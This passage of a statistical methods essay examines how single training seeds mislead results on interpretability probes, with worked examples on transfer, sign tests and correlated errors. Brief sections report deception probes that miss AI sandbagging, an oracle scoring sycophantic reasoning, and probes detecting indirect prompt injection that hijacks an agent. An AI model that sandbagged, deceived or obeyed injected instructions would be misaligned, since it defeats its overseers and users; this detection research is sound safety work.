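| Last layer, SciQ | Same dataset | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Last layer, SciQ | Several others, mixed tasks | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Last layer, SciQ | Several, different task | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
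| Middle layer, three datasets | Same dataset | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Middle layer, three datasets | Several others, mixed tasks | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Middle layer, three datasets | Several, different task | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The spread across seeds is three to six times as large on a different task as on familiar data. On the new task, the last-layer probe averages −0.02 over five seeds, which is chance, but a reader who saw only the reported seed would conclude that the probe's ranking had reversed. In the main results, the last-layer probe averages −0.14 over three datasets. Replacing its SciQ score with the five-seed mean would raise that average to about −0.04.

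Stacey and colleagues describe the variance as low and argue that the fall from 0.10 to 0.05, when they average over three datasets, supports the reliability of their single-seed results. They are right about their main conclusion, because the five-seed mean drops from 0.58 to 0.31 to 0.22 as the training data become less like the test data, and the seed cannot explain drops of that size. The finding that SAPLMA does worse than the untrained baseline is also reliable. After training on several datasets from a different task, SAPLMA scores 0.22 below the baseline, a gap of more than four standard deviations, and the baseline has no seed to vary.

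The rankings of the probes are much less certain. With a standard deviation of 0.05, two single runs must differ by 0.14 to be distinguishable at the 5% level, or by about 0.20 if we allow for estimating the standard deviation from five runs. On Llama, SAPLMA's lead over the next-best probe is below both thresholds, at 0.11 after training on several different-task datasets and 0.07 after training on one. Stacey and colleagues conclude that this simple probe is the most robust, but on Gemma it comes first at only one of the four shifted steps. HUQ-SATMD beats the baseline by less than the seed variation measured for SAPLMA in the same setting.

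Their preference for middle layers is better supported. When the probe is trained on a different task and tested on SciQ, the mean over five seeds is 0.29 for the middle layer and −0.02 for the last, a gap of more than three standard errors.

Averaging over datasets makes the reported results more stable without making the probe itself more stable. If the seed affected each dataset independently, averaging over three would reduce a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.06, close to what Stacey and colleagues found. Someone who uses the probe on one kind of question still faces a standard deviation of 0.10, which is a third of the average score. The appendix covers only SAPLMA. The two-layer Uhead probe, whose drop to −0.36 is the most striking result in the main table, has a single seed.

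*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. The paper trained linear probes on 11 language models to separate correct from incorrect answers, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. AUROC on that dataset ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and for ten of the models the standard deviation over three seeds was below 0.02. When probes were tested on other datasets, the standard deviation for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B was about 0.20.

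With a standard deviation of 0.20, a single transfer score is close to meaningless. The TruthfulQA probe for Mistral-7B averaged 0.394 on three other datasets, only half a standard deviation below chance, so the score is weak evidence of a reversed ranking. Cho and colleagues suggest that the dataset and the model may be poorly matched. Their seeds set the data splits, not the initial weights. So even a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, whose training error has a single minimum, can vary widely on new data if a different training sample moves that minimum.

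### Why runs that agree can diverge

The best-known demonstration of this effect is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On test data similar to the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The runs were also tested on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs.

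All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training data. Depending on the run, a researcher with only one could have reported that BERT ignores word order or that it often handles word order correctly, and either report would have been accurate about the model tested.

McCoy and colleagues think the training error has many low points, and that a learner with few built-in biases is equally likely to reach any of them. Later research supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the runs that did well on a group of such sentences used syntax, while the others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The two kinds of model also lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with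 higher error between them, so a little more training would probably not turn one kind into the other.

The general name for the problem is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) describe a pipeline, the whole procedure for training and validating a model, as underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on the test data. People then treat those models as interchangeable, although the models may behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues found examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

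A small invented example shows how a linear probe can be underspecified. Suppose that the activations contain two features, a and b. In the training data both are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The probe computes

p = σ(w₁a + w₂b)

Since a and b are always equal, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the output, so weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give identical results on any test set of the same kind. If a still matches correctness on new data but b has reversed, the output depends on w₁ − w₂ instead. The probe then ranks every answer correctly with weights (2, 0), ranks every answer backwards with (0, 2), and gives all answers the same score with (1, 1).

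With a penalty on large weights, training produces (1, 1) every time, so the runs would agree, but this probe is useless on the new data and extremely sensitive to small changes in its weights. If a different split of the training examples produced (1.05, 0.95), the AUROC on the new data would be 1, while (0.95, 1.05) would give 0. Real activations are much messier, but this may be how Cho and colleagues got a spread of 0.20 from penalised regressions that differed only in their data splits.

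A good validation score also cannot identify the runs that will transfer, because all the candidates have one. The remedy is training data in which a and b sometimes disagree. Cho and colleagues tried something similar by training on several datasets at once and testing on one they had left out. The average AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.806 for Mistral-7B and from 0.660 to 0.905 for Qwen2-7B, but the three older, smaller GPT-2 models gained at most 0.052.

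### Reading a transfer score

A probe can lose accuracy on new data even when nothing is wrong with its weights. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used MMLU questions to train probes on two large reasoning models. The probes predicted, partway through a chain of thought, which of four options the model would finally choose. On held-out MMLU questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning, compared with 28% for a control trained on random labels.

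They then applied the MMLU probes to GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 67.8% of the time and the one for GPT-OSS 120B 50.7%. Guessing would give about 25%, so both probes clearly transfer. With 157 test questions, the standard error is at most about 4 points for each probe, so the 17-point gap between them is probably real.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. The researchers tuned the training settings on DeepSeek-R1 and reused most of them for GPT-OSS, and another seed might have changed either score. They also report scores from the layer that did best on GPQA, which was layer 39 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with layer 32 on MMLU. Because this choice uses the new data, the scores are somewhat better than a strict zero-shot test would give, but not by enough to change the comparison with chance.

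The DeepSeek-R1 probe may work just as well on GPQA despite the drop from 88% to 67.8%, because the model may not settle on an answer to hard questions until late in its reasoning. No probe could predict the answer before then. Boppana and colleagues favour this explanation because accuracy on GPQA starts low and climbs as the reasoning proceeds. Training a probe on GPQA from the beginning would have tested it, but the dataset has only 198 questions.

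They fine-tuned the MMLU probes on about 20 GPQA questions, which raised accuracy by 0.2 points at most, and took this as a reason to use direct transfer throughout. But they used a learning rate of 0.00001. At that rate, the probe had learned nothing even from the full MMLU training set, and its accuracy had stayed at about 25.5%. Training on about 20 questions at the same rate could hardly have changed the weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy could have improved.

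A probe can still rank examples well on a new task when its threshold no longer works. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe for GPT-OSS was well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA. A user who stops the model's reasoning once the probe reaches 90% confidence would therefore stop too early more often on GPQA. Bauer and colleagues found a more extreme case when they asked an activation oracle whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic (bent towards what the user wanted to hear). The oracle answered "No" almost regardless of the question, and its accuracy was 0.50. Accuracy alone would not have shown that its internal score for "Yes" relative to "No" tended to be higher on the sycophantic examples, with an AUROC of 0.83.

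Sometimes a probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones on a new dataset. Cho and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA probes to HaluEval, a dataset of questions with source passages and answers, and got AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47. A new probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, so the information was there, but the weight vectors of the old and new probes were almost at right angles. The old probe had learned a direction that separates right from wrong answers in TruthfulQA but tracks something else in HaluEval.

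Probes for deception can reverse even more completely. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, released datasets of honest and deceptive answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Linear probes trained on role-play dialogues, using five smaller open models that read those answers, had AUROCs between 0.16 and 0.27 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They usually ranked a deceptive answer as more honest than an honest one. Probes trained on the sandbagging answers scored at least 0.99 on held-out examples, even with a base model that has only a billion weights.

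Flipping the sign of the role-play probes would have given respectable scores, from 0.73 to 0.84. But nobody could know to flip it without labelled sandbagging examples, and anyone who has those can train on them. The role-play data are free conversation and the sandbagging data are multiple choice, so the probes may have learned features of format or style. A single unlucky seed is unlikely to explain a reversal in all five models, although models given the same texts can share a confound.

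### Guessing the surrounding text

Even a correct answer from an activation oracle on a new task can be misleading. Users can ask an oracle questions that never came up in its training, so almost every use is a zero-shot test. But activations contain a lot of information about the nearby words, and the oracle's training includes many exercises in recovering those words. If a user asks whether the base model doubts its last calculation, the oracle might reconstruct a phrase such as "wait, that can't be right" and answer as any reader of the transcript would. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion.

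Such an answer is correct, but the user could have got it by reading the transcript. Training with more seeds would not reveal this problem, because every run uses the same exercises.

One defence against text inversion is to ask questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part, while the oracle sees activations from the first part only. They told Sonnet to write questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations, for example because the model was already planning its next step. They used these questions for training, and also designed their benchmark, AObench, to resist text inversion.

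Another baseline is to give the text to an ordinary language model and ask it the same question. Like answer probability for correctness probes, this baseline has no access to the activations. Bauer and colleagues used it on a task that asks why Qwen3-8B is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the last token's activation. It averaged 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens, which beat Qwen3-8B reading the full text. This suggests that the oracle uses more than the text. The evidence would be stronger if the text-only model had also been trained to answer such questions, as the oracle had.

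A stricter control keeps the nearby words identical and changes only what came before them. Researchers tried this on Qwen3-32B with word problems, some complete and some missing a necessary figure. In both versions the model wrote neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to", and the oracle had to predict from the activations of those phrases whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. Either the oracle was relying on the words, or the activations at those tokens don't encode that a figure is missing. A linear probe trained on the same activations could help decide between these explanations.

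## One run on each of several models

A probe reads the activations of one model, so a new base model normally requires new probe weights. Training a separate probe for each of several base models therefore adds training runs, which a zero-shot test doesn't. If a method beats its rival on six base models, one lucky seed can't explain the result. These runs also test whether the method works on other models, which repeated runs on a single model can't do. Liu and colleagues used this check when they added Apertus-8B to their OLMo models.

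### Counting wins

The sign test turns such agreement into a probability. Suppose methods A and B are equally good, so that chance alone determines which one scores higher on each base model. The probability that A wins on all m models is then

(1/2)^m

The probability of winning three out of three by chance is 0.125, which is weak evidence. It falls to 0.031 for five out of five and 0.016 for six out of six. A single loss weakens the case a lot, since the probability of at least five wins out of six is 0.11. These one-sided figures suit researchers who named the expected winner in advance. For anyone else, the probabilities are twice as large.

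The sign test is convenient for single runs because it doesn't require an estimate of seed variation. Its null hypothesis treats the result on each model as a fair coin toss, which already includes the effect of the seed. But the test ignores the size of each win and assumes that the results on different models are independent.

### Shared errors

The runs are rarely independent, because researchers usually train all the probes on the same questions, with the same code and settings, and test them on the same items. If the test set happens to contain many items that suit A, A will have an advantage on every base model. Using one seed throughout adds to the problem, because it may fix the data split and the order of the examples for every model.

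Seed 42 beat the five-seed mean on all five of Zhang and colleagues' base models. That result would pass a sign test, but tuning with seed 42 probably explains it.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of the m results, and σ the standard deviation of each. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

*Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) uses this formula for cross-validation, which splits one dataset into training and test parts in several ways and averages the scores. Independent results would give σ²/m, so m correlated results are worth only

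m_eff = m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With six models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of runs is 6/3.5, or about 1.7. Adding models barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs on coding problems, uses the same factor to work out how much too narrow an interval becomes when it treats correlated runs as independent. For six models with a correlation of 0.5, the true interval is √3.5, or 1.9, times as wide.

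Correlated errors also make the sign test less reliable. If the errors are normally distributed and ρ is 0.5, each result is the sum of a shared part and an individual part with equal variances. If the methods are equally good, A wins on all six models only when the shared part, with its sign reversed, is lower than all six individual parts. These seven numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, so this happens one time in seven.

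| Models, all won by A | Chance if independent | Chance if ρ = 0.5 | Effective number of runs if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.048 | 1.9 |

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the actual value can't be estimated from the six results. A shared error moves all six in the same direction, so they agree just as closely whether it is large or zero. Measuring it would require repeating the study with other data, labels or settings. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that the choice of settings also changes results markedly, so reusing one set of settings for every model can hide a source of error.

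The correlation is likely to be high when the base models are closely related. For example, the ordinary, instruction-following and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B all start from the same pretrained weights, so they are closer to one model than to three. The correlation should be lower when the models come from different developers and each probe is trained on answers from its own base model.

Whether the models share an error also depends on the claim. Any advantage the dataset gives A is part of the result if researchers claim only that A beats B on this dataset, but it is an error shared by every model if they claim that A will beat B on other people's data. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that attempt the same problem many times. Attempts at one fixed problem were almost uncorrelated (0.0007), but attempts pooled over a whole benchmark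 are correlated because some problems are harder than others.

Researchers choose base models that have public weights and fit on their hardware, and often ones that can already do the task, so the models tested aren't a random sample of all models. Even if the probe works on every one, the result supports a claim only about similar models. Extending the claim to a much larger or differently trained model takes a separate argument.

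### Six models and one shortcut

Results from several models can agree closely and still be misleading, as a study of prompt-injection probes shows. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained linear probes on six open models from four families to detect when an agent had just read injected text.

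The standard test compares those moments with other moments from the same attacked conversations. Every model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99, and the median was 0.99. But injections tend to arrive at predictable points and to lengthen what the agent reads. A logistic regression that used four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three text lengths, but none of the model's activations, scored between 0.96 and 0.98.

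Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. The median AUROC fell to 0.87, with individual models between 0.80 and 0.95. The probes had therefore learned something about injections, but at the default threshold they also falsely flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. They flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

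More seeds would not have exposed the flaw. Kale and Vishwanath averaged each probe's scores over five seeds, so the six results came from thirty training runs, all on data with the same shortcut. A different comparison exposed the flaw, and they could have made that comparison with one run on one model.

To fix this, they added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data. They fitted the same kind of logistic regression with and without the additions, to separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier. In applications from the training data, AUROC against the clean twins rose on all six models, from a median of 0.92 to 0.98. Results were mixed in new applications.

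### Better on average or better on most models

The table gives the percentage of attacks that each of the two versions caught in new applications when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of clean twins.

| Base model | Standard data | With added examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 96 | +6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26 | 31 | +5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 62 | 54 | −8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 58 | 58 | 0 |
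| gpt-oss-20b | 92 | 91 | −1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49 | 82 | +33 |

The added examples produced an average gain of 5.8 points across the six models, but the average would be 0.4 points without Gemma. "Works on average" is a fair description of these six models, but a reader working with a different model would also want to know how many of the six improved.

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three claims that a comparison of two algorithms on several datasets might support: that one algorithm is better on at least one dataset, on at least u of them, or on all of them. According to the paper, older methods such as counting wins establish only the first. The same mathematics applies when the comparison is across several base models instead of datasets.

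In a sign test, six wins out of six are evidence against the idea that A and B are equally good everywhere, but they don't establish that A is better on every model. If A were certain to win on four models and evenly matched with B on the other two, it would still win all six a quarter of the time.

To support a claim about at least u of m models, researchers first test each model separately and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. If p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest, the p-value for the claim is

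(m − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

They start at u = 1 and stop when the result exceeds 0.05. The last u that passed is the number of models they can claim. This version, based on the Bonferroni correction, is valid however the results are correlated.

Dror and colleagues applied it to a comparison of two systems that judge whether product reviews are positive. The comparison covered 12 pairings of training and test topics, and the newer system was significantly better on 10 of them at the 5% level. The sixth-smallest p-value was 0.0038, and seven times that is 0.027, which is below the 0.05 threshold. The seventh-smallest was 0.0119, and six times that is 0.071, which is above it. The data therefore support the claim that the newer system is better on at least 6 of the 12 pairings.

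In a simulation of 100 comparisons between equally good algorithms, many of them correlated, counting the significant results produced at least one false win 94% of the time. The Bonferroni version reduced that to 4.6%. An alternative based on Fisher's method, which is often more sensitive but assumes independence, had a rate of 23%. The Bonferroni version is the appropriate choice when base models share training data and test items, because their results may not be independent.

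Dror and colleagues calculated their p-values from test items. With one run per base model, the result therefore applies only to the specific probes that were trained, and new runs could still reverse some of the wins.

### A different model or a different seed

Readers of a multi-model table naturally compare its rows and look for reasons why the method works better on one model than another. With one run per model, they can't tell whether the model or the seed caused the difference. The score on base model i is

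score_i = θ + M_i + R_i + test-set error

where θ is now the method's average over base models as well as seeds, M_i is the effect of the model and R_i the effect of that particular run. A single score gives only the sum. Separating the two effects requires at least two runs on some of the models.

Zhang and colleagues ran five seeds per model, so differences between models can be separated from seed variation. The means for their four Qwen models have a standard deviation of 0.002. Seed variation alone would produce about 0.005, so there is no sign that the probe works better on one Qwen model than another. Mistral-7B's mean is too far below the others for seed variation to explain.

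Base models also come from single training runs. Researchers often report which attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, perform a given function. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper that finds two "noun phrase heads" in the fourth layer of the small model Pythia-14M. Trott asks whether retraining that model with another seed would produce the same heads.

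In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied one simple kind of attention head, which attends to the previous token, in several seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads developed similarly across seeds, but their positions in the network were less consistent. They also appeared earlier and became stronger in the larger models. Having several seeds at each size allowed Trott to attribute these differences to size. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, also checked seed and size separately, repeating its experiments on other seeds of Pythia-14M and its analyses on the larger Pythia-410M.

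In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a language model with 51 million weights using six different seeds, but did not use several seeds for larger models. All six versions of the small model learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text, but they used different sets of attention heads. One relied on four heads in the first layer, while another also used heads in the last two layers.

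Xu then studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero after Xu removed two heads from OLMo, four from OLMoE or eleven from Pythia. Xu describes this as a difference across architectures but acknowledges that there is only one trained copy of each model. The small model's heads changed from seed to seed even with the architecture held fixed, so the same result in a second copy of Pythia might require removing a different number of heads.

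### A control drawn once

The same paper contains an example of how a single random draw can look like a property of a model. Xu removes the identified heads by setting their output to zero to show that they matter, then removes an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers as a control. If accuracy falls only when the identified heads are removed, those particular heads were responsible. No training takes place, and the seed determines which control heads Xu removes.

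The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end, so the model should predict B. When Xu removed the random control heads drawn with seed 123, Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Removing them seemed to release an ability that the intact model hardly showed. Xu then drew eight more sets of control heads for each model.

| Model | No heads removed | Control, seed 123 | Mean of eight more seeds | Standard deviation | Range |
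|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 | 3.85–15.60% |

The original draw was typical for OLMo, but for Pythia it was higher than all eight of the others. One of those eight reached 28.30%, and the other seven averaged about 5.1%, close to the intact model's score. Xu ran three more experiments to find a mechanism behind the jump, but none reproduced it, and Xu concluded that seed variation dominated the result. Pythia differs from the other two models mainly in how much the control varies across seeds. A reader with only the seed-123 column would have seen a striking difference between the models but could not have known this.

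Based on this experience, Xu considers one seed adequate when the control has a small, one-sided effect, as when accuracy stays near the starting level. Xu recommends at least five seeds when the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction. By Xu's account, only the Pythia result needed the extra seeds.

A single run is a poor guide to whether more runs are needed. The rule would have flagged that result, but only because seed 123 came first. If Xu had started with one of the seven lower draws, the effect would probably have looked small, and following the rule would have meant stopping there.

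Xu also doesn't apply the rule consistently. In the paper's main induction experiment, the control lowered OLMoE's accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, a loss of nearly three quarters. Xu suggests this happened because the layers contain many other heads involved in induction. That may be right, but the effect is large and comes from one seed. For all three models, the same control scores also appear in an experiment on a different group of eight or nine heads, which suggests that Xu used one draw per model for both experiments.

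A companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), provides a better test because it reports controls both at one seed and over ten. It studies the heads that attend to the repeated name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In OLMoE, the single-seed control lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, a drop small enough to satisfy the rule. Over ten seeds, the control lowered it by an average of 10.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.5.

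In OLMo 1B, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 32 points, while the control, which removed random heads using a single seed, raised it by 5. Xu called the contrast essentially infinite. The rule would have required more seeds here because the control's effect had an unexpected sign. With ten seeds, the control lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average. Removing the chosen heads still had 4.8 times the effect of removing random ones, so the main finding held, but OLMo no longer had the clearest result because the ratio in Pythia was 7.4.

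The rule therefore gave the right answer for OLMo and the wrong one for OLMoE. Fixing the number of seeds before seeing any results would avoid this problem. For controls like these, extra seeds require no training, only more evaluations of a finished model.

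## Estimating seed variation without repeating everything

Researchers who can't repeat a whole study can usually repeat part of it. They can refit a probe on stored activations, rerun one experiment out of many, repeat the study on a smaller model or benchmark, or test late checkpoints from a run they already have. Each shortcut misses some source of variation. Most also yield only three to five runs, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

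### How little a few runs reveal

Suppose k runs have an observed standard deviation of s. If scores follow a normal curve, (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation σ therefore runs

from s√((k − 1)/χ²_high) to s√((k − 1)/χ²_low)

where χ²_low and χ²_high cut off the bottom and top 2.5% of that distribution.

| Runs | Lower limit for σ | Upper limit for σ |
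|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 s | 32 s |
| 3 | 0.52 s | 6.3 s |
| 4 | 0.57 s | 3.7 s |
| 5 | 0.60 s | 2.9 s |
| 10 | 0.69 s | 1.8 s |

If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.010 AUROC, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.063. The standard deviation measured from three runs is less than half the true one 22% of the time, which makes a method look much steadier than it is. With ten runs, this happens about 1% of the time.

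Scores don't always follow a normal curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition with different seeds. At many model sizes, their scores on sums longer than those in training fell into two clusters, one high and one low. If one run in five lands in the low cluster, three runs will all miss it 51% of the time, and the interval above will then be far too narrow.

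### Refitting on stored activations

Refitting means training and evaluating the probe again on the same answers and activations, which takes about 2.5 hours for Liu and colleagues' probe. Repeated fits show how much the results vary with initial weights, data order and dropout, but not with the labels, the data split or the choice of settings.

Changing the initial weights alone may capture most of the randomness in training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs for each source of randomness in a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent, the combined standard deviation would be 0.0105. Five runs per source can't rule out independence, but Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, who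 used 200 runs per source in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also warn against adding the variances.

Refits can also capture some of the variation in the data without new answers from the base model. The researcher can draw a new split from the stored examples for each refit. If the researcher has kept the mark for each sampled answer, the labels can vary too. For a prompt with eight marked answers, the researcher can draw eight marks at random with replacement and use their average as the new label. This slightly understates the noise, because a prompt with eight correct answers always gets the same label, but it takes much less compute than sampling the answers again.

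### Tuning once and varying everything else

Settings such as the learning rate remain fixed in all these refits. Researchers usually choose them by trying many combinations on one split with one seed, and another split might have favoured a different combination. To include this variation, they must repeat the search for every run, which takes about k × T fits for k runs and T trials per search.

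Bouthillier and colleagues propose an estimator that needs less compute. The researcher searches for settings once, then makes k runs that keep those settings but vary every other source of randomness together. If the search takes T fits, the total is about k + T fits. In their experiments, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours with a single search.

Reusing the same settings saves computation, but all the runs then share any peculiarity of those settings. Their errors are therefore correlated, and extra runs help less and less, as with correlated base models. The average is also biased. If the settings happen to suit the original split unusually well or badly, the average will converge to a different value than repeated tuning would give.

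Varying more sources of randomness lowers the correlation between runs. Bouthillier and colleagues compared versions of the estimator on five tasks, using up to 100 runs. When they varied only the initial weights, the average was never more accurate than about two runs with full tuning. When they varied only the data split, it was as accurate as two to ten such runs, depending on the task, and when they varied everything except the settings, it was as accurate as two to 100. All these versions take the same amount of compute, so there is little reason to vary only the initial weights unless the goal is to measure their effect.

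Zhang and colleagues checked five seeds while keeping the settings, labels and test items fixed. This showed how much the scores depend on the seed, but the averages probably contain more shared error than averages from five fully independent runs would.

### Only the headline result, or only the baseline

A study with dozens of results can repeat only the experiment behind the most important one. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether language models benefit from training on artificial data, such as strings of brackets, before training on ordinary text. Training its three-billion-weight models on ordinary text took about 1.07 trillion tokens in all, so most configurations had a single run. The researchers trained each approach with two more seeds for the data mixture their conclusions relied on most. Each new seed changed the initial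 weights and the data order.

They report that the overall benefit kept its direction and size. A secondary result, the error on recalling text word for word, was less steady. It fell by 0.033 on average but rose by 0.014 with one of the three seeds, so the researchers base their claim about recall on the drop recurring in other configurations.

The repeated mixture had also shown the largest gain at that model size for one kind of artificial data. A result that stands out among many single runs is probably partly due to luck, so the new seeds alone give a fairer estimate of the gain than an average that includes the original run. Repeating only the headline result leaves the seed variation in every other cell unknown.

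When a study compares many changes with one baseline, repeating the baseline may be more useful. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this, retraining one recipe to find a noise floor for all the others. The variation from training was about twice the sampling error.

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas had tested eight changes to the training of a language model with 163 million weights, once each. Six lowered the test loss, by 0.013 to 0.090. Each run took 3.4 hours on eight rented processors and cost more than $50, so Thomas retrained only the baseline. Retraining with the original seed, on a different machine and more than a month later, produced exactly the same weights. Two other seeds lowered the loss from 3.692 to 3.673 and 3.654. Changing the seed alone lowered the loss by up to 0.038, a larger drop than three of the six successful changes produced.

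Thomas then measured the two sources of variation separately. The standard deviation was 0.0121 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0087 when only the later randomness did. Thomas concludes that initial weights cause most of the variation, and that most changes tested from the same initial weights had real effects. Three runs for each source are too few to establish this. If the two true standard deviations were equal, the first measured one would still be at least this much larger about a third of the time.

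The repeats were more informative about the baseline. The original run was the worst of seven distinct versions, with a loss 0.017 above their average. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update, had seemed to improve the loss by 0.014 compared with that run, but its result was slightly worse than the baseline average.

To distinguish one new run from the average of k baseline runs at the 5% level, the gap must exceed

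t × s√(1 + 1/k)

where t is 4.30 for three baseline runs and 2.45 for seven. With the baseline and its two reseeded versions, the threshold is 0.094. Even the most successful change, a new learning-rate schedule, falls short with a gain of 0.071. With all seven runs the threshold drops to 0.032, and the schedule passes easily. This treats the seven as independent, although some share their initial weights.

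The formula also assumes that the changed model varies as much as the baseline. Kramár and colleagues' probe designs differed greatly in stability, so estimating variation from repeats of a stable baseline can make a much less stable new design look better or worse than it is.

### A smaller base model

A study on a smaller base model can repeat every step, including generating the base model's answers. This captures every source of variation, but only at the smaller size.

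*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares four language model designs. Repeating the training runs at every size would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained all four designs with three seeds at a small size, on 10 billion tokens. The new design's loss was 0.050 lower than the standard design's (p = 0.0004) and 0.015 lower than that of another design (p = 0.002). The tests account for having only three seeds, so the results are good evidence at that size. Applying them to the larger models requires assuming that seed variation stays small compared with the gaps between designs.

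Seed variation can change with model size in either direction. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) trained versions of BERT on molecules with five seeds per size. The 95% margin on the validation loss fell from 0.0053 for the smallest version to 0.0011 for the standard one, but only from 1.1% to 0.8% as a share of the loss. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, and substantial differences remained when the data order stayed fixed.

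The spread among Zhang and colleagues' probes shows no steady trend with model size either. Among the four Qwen models, it was widest for the smallest and second widest for the largest. With five runs per model, the four spreads are compatible with a single underlying value.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of Pythia to study stability across model sizes. With five existing runs, this gave ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each seed changed the initial weights and the makeup of the training batches. Every run took 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints.

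Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and runs of different sizes went through similar learning phases at similar times. The researchers also trained linear probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, on checkpoints of every run. The probes' scores followed nearly the same course at each size, with an average correlation of 0.99. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the stability of small models strongly indicates that of larger ones. But the correlation compares how scores change during training, so it doesn't show that the spread between seeds is the same at each size.

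Repeating training only on a smaller model can miss failures that occur in a larger one. The researchers looked at four tasks on which every model beat guessing and flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They flagged only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, the largest size. Both had sudden spikes in training loss and drops in accuracy. Two failures can't establish that larger models fail more often, but someone who repeated only the 160-million-weight model would have seen neither. Two failures in ten runs at the largest size are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

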